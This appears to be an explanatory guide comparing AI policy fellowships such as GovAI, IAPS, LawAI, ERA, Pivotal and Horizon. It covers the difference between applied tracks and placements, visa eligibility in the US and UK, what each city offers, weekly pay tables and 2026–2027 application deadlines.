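Projects on GovAI's applied track, such as running events or training policymakers, require different skills from writing a research paper. A fellow who trains policymakers, for example, has to find out what they don't yet understand, persuade them to attend and check whether they learned anything. Someone who has run events or managed a team may do this better than a strong researcher.

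IAPS's applied track, with its workshops and policy memos, is closer to policy analysis. The public consultation that Tereza Zoumpalova led with The Future Society in 2024 is an example of what applied work can involve on any track. The organiser of a consultation like this has to recruit participants, meet a deadline set by someone else's summit, and report views they may not share.

An applied project usually gives the fellow more control than a placement does, and a clearer result. A fellow can show a future employer the training programme they designed, whereas much of what a congressional fellow writes is confidential or goes out under a member's name. But three months on one project teach a fellow less about how an institution makes decisions than a placement does, because a placed fellow sees which memos the boss ignores and why sensible proposals are sometimes dropped in meetings.

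### Two borderline cases

In a placement, the host institution can change the fellow's work, even if that work is all research. Suppose a Horizon junior fellow spends six months at a think tank writing a report on chip smuggling. An IAPS research fellow could be writing much the same report within a mentor's existing work, but the IAPS fellow would lead the analysis and the mentor would advise. The think tank can take the Horizon fellow off the report in the third month and ask for help with a colleague's congressional testimony instead. Some think tanks probably leave their fellows alone, which would make the placement similar to a longer research track. A fellow can find out during matching by asking who chose the previous fellow's topics.

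Suppose a GovAI fellow takes on a project that the UK's AI Security Institute has pitched, such as a review of how other industries report accidents. The institute has set the question and will use the answer, as a placement host would. But the fellow plans the work and does it from GovAI's office, so this is an applied project, and the fellow should not list it on a CV as a government job. They will probably see little of the institute's internal debates or confidential material. If the institute gave the fellow a desk, a line manager and new tasks each week, the project would effectively become a placement.

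## United States or United Kingdom and Europe: eligibility, pay and dates

Fellows on a Horizon placement work in Washington, need permission to work in the United States and deal with American policy. In several of the other programmes, the location, the work permission required and the policy focus don't all relate to the same country, so an applicant can easily misread a label like "US fellowship" or "UK/EU fellowship".

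LawAI's EU Law track is the clearest example. LawAI expects its Summer 2027 fellows to work in Cambridge, UK, on how the EU regulates AI and how national approaches (currently Germany's) fit with that. A German lawyer, who can work in Brussels without a visa, would normally need one to take part in person, while a British lawyer would not, even without having studied EU law.

Every IAPS fellow in Spring 2027 starts with two weeks in Washington, from 22 February to 5 March, and IAPS helps with the cost of travel and accommodation. During those weeks, fellows meet their mentors, train on AI systems and policy, plan their projects and attend roundtables and briefings. They then spend ten weeks in Washington, in London or at home. A fellow from Nairobi could therefore attend the opening weeks and then work on American chip export controls from home, without ever having permission to take a job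 in the United States.

GovAI's research fellows in London can also study any country's policy. Someone who can't work in the United States could write about American regulation from London, though they would have fewer chances to meet the people who make it.

### Who may work where

A right to work is legal permission to take a job in a country without the employer sponsoring a visa. People who lack it have more options in Britain than in the United States.

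GovAI can sponsor three-month temporary work visas for its London fellowships in Winter 2027. Fellows who need one must stay for some time in the country where they apply while the application is processed, so it's best not to plan travel just before the start. GovAI doesn't sponsor visas for its Washington fellowship that winter, which is open only to people who already have the right to work in the United States.

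IAPS does not sponsor work visas for either country. Fellows in Washington need the right to work in the US for the whole Spring 2027 programme, from 22 February to 14 May. IAPS can hire remote fellows in many countries but not all, and asks applicants to check theirs. Foreign fellows must get their own visas for the opening event, with an invitation letter from IAPS. IAPS planned to finish selection by early December, about eleven weeks before the programme starts, and in some countries the wait for a US visa appointment can be longer than that. IAPS sometimes allows a late start in exceptional circumstances, but fellows who start late miss some or all of the event.

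LawAI will try to arrange visa sponsorship on both its US and EU Law tracks in Summer 2027, but it promises more to EU Law fellows. For them, a partner organisation assesses each case and the UK Home Office decides on the visa. LawAI pays the application fee and health surcharge, and arranges remote participation if the application fails. On the US track, LawAI says only that it will make every reasonable effort and that fellows must have valid permission to work wherever they are based. It considers remote work case by case, but takes the ability to attend in person into account when selecting law students. A foreign law student who needs a US visa should therefore ask about remote work before relying on it.

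ERA offers visa support for its January 2027 intake but does not say what that includes. In August 2026, ERA promised on its home page to cover visas, which suggests that it at least pays the fees.

It is less clear whether Pivotal sponsors visas. Häberli and colleagues do not mention them in their notice for the third quarter of 2026, though Pivotal evidently expects some fellows from abroad, since Harvard FAS career services told students that the previous cohort would get help with travel from the United States. Even if Pivotal does sponsor visas, timing could be a problem, because it promised decisions by 22 May for a start on 29 June, leaving just over five weeks to get one. Anyone without a right to work in Britain should ask Pivotal about visas before applying.

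Horizon does not require citizenship for its 2027 intake, according to the posting at Rutgers University, but fellows need a right to work in the United States and must live in or near Washington during the placement. A green-card holder can work at any think tank, and congressional offices can legally take non-citizens. Executive branch placements are much harder to get, because many federal posts require a security clearance, which non-citizens struggle to obtain, and agencies tend to be wary of hiring them. Ogar lists US citizenship as a requirement for the 2026 intake of the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places people only in the executive branch. A green-card holder applying to the main fellowship would do better on the Congress or think tank track. Junior fellows are unaffected, since Horizon places them only at think tanks.

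### What each city offers

Fellows in Washington can meet congressional staff, agency officials and think tank researchers in an ordinary week. IAPS gives its Washington fellows a desk, daily lunch and regular events, and these fellows say the relationships they form in the office are among the most valuable parts of the programme. For Winter 2027, GovAI may let people who already work in relevant jobs in Washington, such as think tank researchers and government staff, take the fellowship part-time for proportionate pay.

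The British government and its AI Security Institute are in London, as are Google DeepMind and GovAI's British office. Pivotal's fellows work at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office for AI safety researchers, and their mentors come from several of these organisations. IAPS also has a London office but warns that it runs fewer activities there than in Washington, so its London fellows may have a quieter three months than fellows at GovAI or Pivotal.

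Cambridge is about an hour from London by train, and its advantage is mostly the university and the researchers around it. ERA typically runs more than 30 events during a fellowship, and people who work on policy for the most advanced AI regularly visit LawAI's office. Cambridge is a poor place to meet many EU officials, but some former LawAI fellows have joined the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

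None of the six organisations offers a fellowship placement inside a British or EU institution. GovAI's applied track comes closest, since it includes projects proposed by the AI Security Institute. GovAI also reports that some of its year-long research scholars have been seconded to government. The main alternative for Brussels is the Talos Fellowship, which has combined training in EU AI policy with placements at think tanks.

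### Pay

The weekly figures below are basic pay before tax, divided by the length of the programme in weeks. For Horizon, the annual salaries from Binghamton University are divided by 52.

| Programme and intake | Basic pay | Per week | Housing or relocation | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI London, Winter 2027 | £12,000 for 12 weeks | £1,000 | None listed | Travel to London, weekday lunches |
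| GovAI Washington, Winter 2027 | $21,000 for 12 weeks | $1,750 | None listed | Travel to Washington, weekday lunches |
| IAPS, Spring 2027 | $18,000 (fellow) or $24,000 (senior fellow) for 12 weeks | $1,500 or $2,000 | $3,000 extra in Washington or London | Support for the opening event, healthcare benefits, $500 for professional development |
| ERA, January 2027 | £10,000 for 10 weeks | £1,000 | None listed | Travel, meals in working hours, visa support |
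| Pivotal, third quarter of 2026 | £6,000 (fellow) or £8,000 (senior fellow) for 9 weeks | £667 or £889 | £2,000 for fellows from outside London | Travel, weekday meals, computing costs |
| LawAI (EU Law), Summer 2027 | £10,000 for 10 weeks | £1,000 | £7,000 for moving to Cambridge | Visa fee and health surcharge |
| LawAI (US), Summer 2027 | $20,000 for 10 weeks | $2,000 | $10,000 for moving to Washington | Travel, lodging and meals for a week of events |
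| Horizon, 2027 | $78,000 (junior fellow), $130,000 (fellow) or $190,000 and more (senior fellow) a year | $1,500, $2,500 or $3,654 and more | Up to $3,000 for moving to Washington | $17,000 towards benefits, $3,000 for professional development |

ERA has given conflicting information about lodging for its January 2027 fellowship. In August 2026, ERA stated on its home page that it would cover lodging for the whole fellowship. By December, the fellowship page listed the £10,000 stipend, visa support, meals and travel, but not lodging. The fellowship page is probably more reliable because it is later and more detailed, so it is safer to budget for rent unless the offer says otherwise.

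Housing money changes how the British programmes rank on pay. GovAI, ERA and LawAI's EU Law track all pay £1,000 a week, but a fellow who moves to Cambridge for LawAI's full ten weeks receives another £7,000, which brings the total to £17,000, or £1,700 a week. If rent is £300 a week everywhere, the LawAI fellow has £1,400 a week left after rent and before tax, a GovAI or ERA fellow has £700, and a Pivotal fellow on the lower rate has £589, even with the housing money. These gaps would narrow for somebody who already lives nearby, because LawAI pays the £7,000, which is taxable, only to people who relocate.

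In Washington, IAPS fellows receive an extra $3,000, which brings their pay to $1,750 a week, the same as GovAI pays there. LawAI pays fellows who relocate $30,000 over ten weeks, and the resulting $3,000 a week is more than a mid-level Horizon fellow earns. LawAI may pay more on either track to people with exceptional experience, and GovAI says it can sometimes make accommodations for Washington fellows who could not afford to take part on the standard stipend.

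Pay is harder to compare between the US and the UK. At $1.30 to the pound, GovAI's London pay is $1,300 a week, about a quarter less than its Washington pay, but this ignores differences in rent, tax and healthcare. The legal form of the payment also matters. GovAI describes its London pay as a salary and its Washington pay as a stipend. On Think Tanks' *Summer 2026 IAPS AI Policy Fellowship* listed that intake as consultancy work, which often leaves people to handle their own tax. It gave a pay range of $15,000 to $22,000, so IAPS seems to have raised its pay for Spring 2027.

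Total pay also depends on how long a fellowship lasts. A Horizon junior fellow earns the same $1,500 a week as a remote IAPS fellow, but for six months, which comes to $39,000. The $17,000 for benefits is extra, though Horizon does not specify in its notice whether junior fellows get all of it for a six-month term. People with enough experience for the AI Rapid Response Fellowship could earn considerably more. Ogar lists 2026 salaries of $170,000 to over $200,000 for fellows and at least $250,000 for senior fellows.

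A short fellowship can be expensive for people with commitments at home. A fellow who keeps a rented flat in Manchester while living in London for three months pays for two homes, and GovAI's Winter 2027 terms include no housing money to cover this. IAPS's remote option may leave that fellow better off, even though the advertised pay is lower.

### When to apply

Of the fellowships in the table below, only LawAI's are still taking applications as of 6 December 2026. Their deadline is 29 January 2027.

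| Programme and intake | Deadline | Fellowship dates |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI London and Washington, Winter 2027 | 12 July 2026 | 18 January to 9 April 2027 |
| ERA, January 2027 | Closed | Ten weeks from 18 January 2027 |
| IAPS, Spring 2027 | Closed | 22 February to 14 May 2027 |
| GovAI London and Washington, Summer 2027 | 22 November 2026 | 7 June to 27 August 2027 |
| LawAI (US), Summer 2027 | 29 January 2027 | 14 June to 20 August 2027 |
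| LawAI (EU Law), Summer 2027 | 29 January 2027 | 28 June to 3 September 2027 |
| Pivotal, third quarter of 2026 | 3 May 2026 | 29 June to 28 August 2026 |
| Horizon, 2027 | 30 August 2026 | Training from January 2027, placement usually from summer |

LawAI considers EU Law applications as they arrive, so applying early gives some advantage. It aims to give final decisions by mid-March on the US track and by the end of March on the EU Law track. Applicants who hold another offer can tell LawAI when they need an answer.

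The dates of the next rounds elsewhere are partly guesswork. Pivotal's next deadline will probably be in early May 2027, judging by its 2026 deadlines. Its previous winter cohort ran from 9 February to 10 April 2026, with a deadline of 30 November 2025, so a similar round for early 2027 would probably have closed already. ERA ran a summer cohort in 2026 but has not announced one for 2027. IAPS took applications for Summer 2026 until 2 February 2026 and has not announced a round after Spring 2027. If GovAI and Horizon repeat their last cycles, the deadline for GovAI's next winter round will be around July 2027 and Horizon's will be around the end of August.

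Last year's deadline may not be a reliable guide to this year's. Applications for GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* closed on 1 March 2026, but those for Summer 2027 closed on 22 November 2026, more than three months earlier in the cycle, so anyone who planned to apply in February has missed the deadline.

Several programmes also overlap. GovAI's winter fellowships and ERA's both start on 18 January 2027 and are full-time, so a person with offers from both must choose one. IAPS starts five weeks later, while both are still running. In summer, GovAI's dates overlap almost completely with LawAI's.

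A fellow can do one fellowship in winter and another in summer. A GovAI winter fellow finishes on 9 April, more than two months before LawAI's US track begins. An IAPS fellow who finishes on 14 May could add a four-week extension, ending on 11 June, and still start at LawAI on 14 June. A twelve-week extension would run until August and rule out both LawAI tracks.

Horizon's part-time training is easier to combine with other work. Someone with offers from both Horizon and GovAI might be able to spend the winter at GovAI and do Horizon's training in the evenings. This would also give them an income for part of the time before Horizon's salary begins. They would need to check with both organisations, since GovAI expects full-time work and Horizon's training ends with a weekend in Washington.

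cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) recommends that people who missed this winter's deadlines fill in expression-of-interest forms, which nearly every programme in the field offers. GovAI has one for upcoming roles, and ERA has a mailing list for future programmes.
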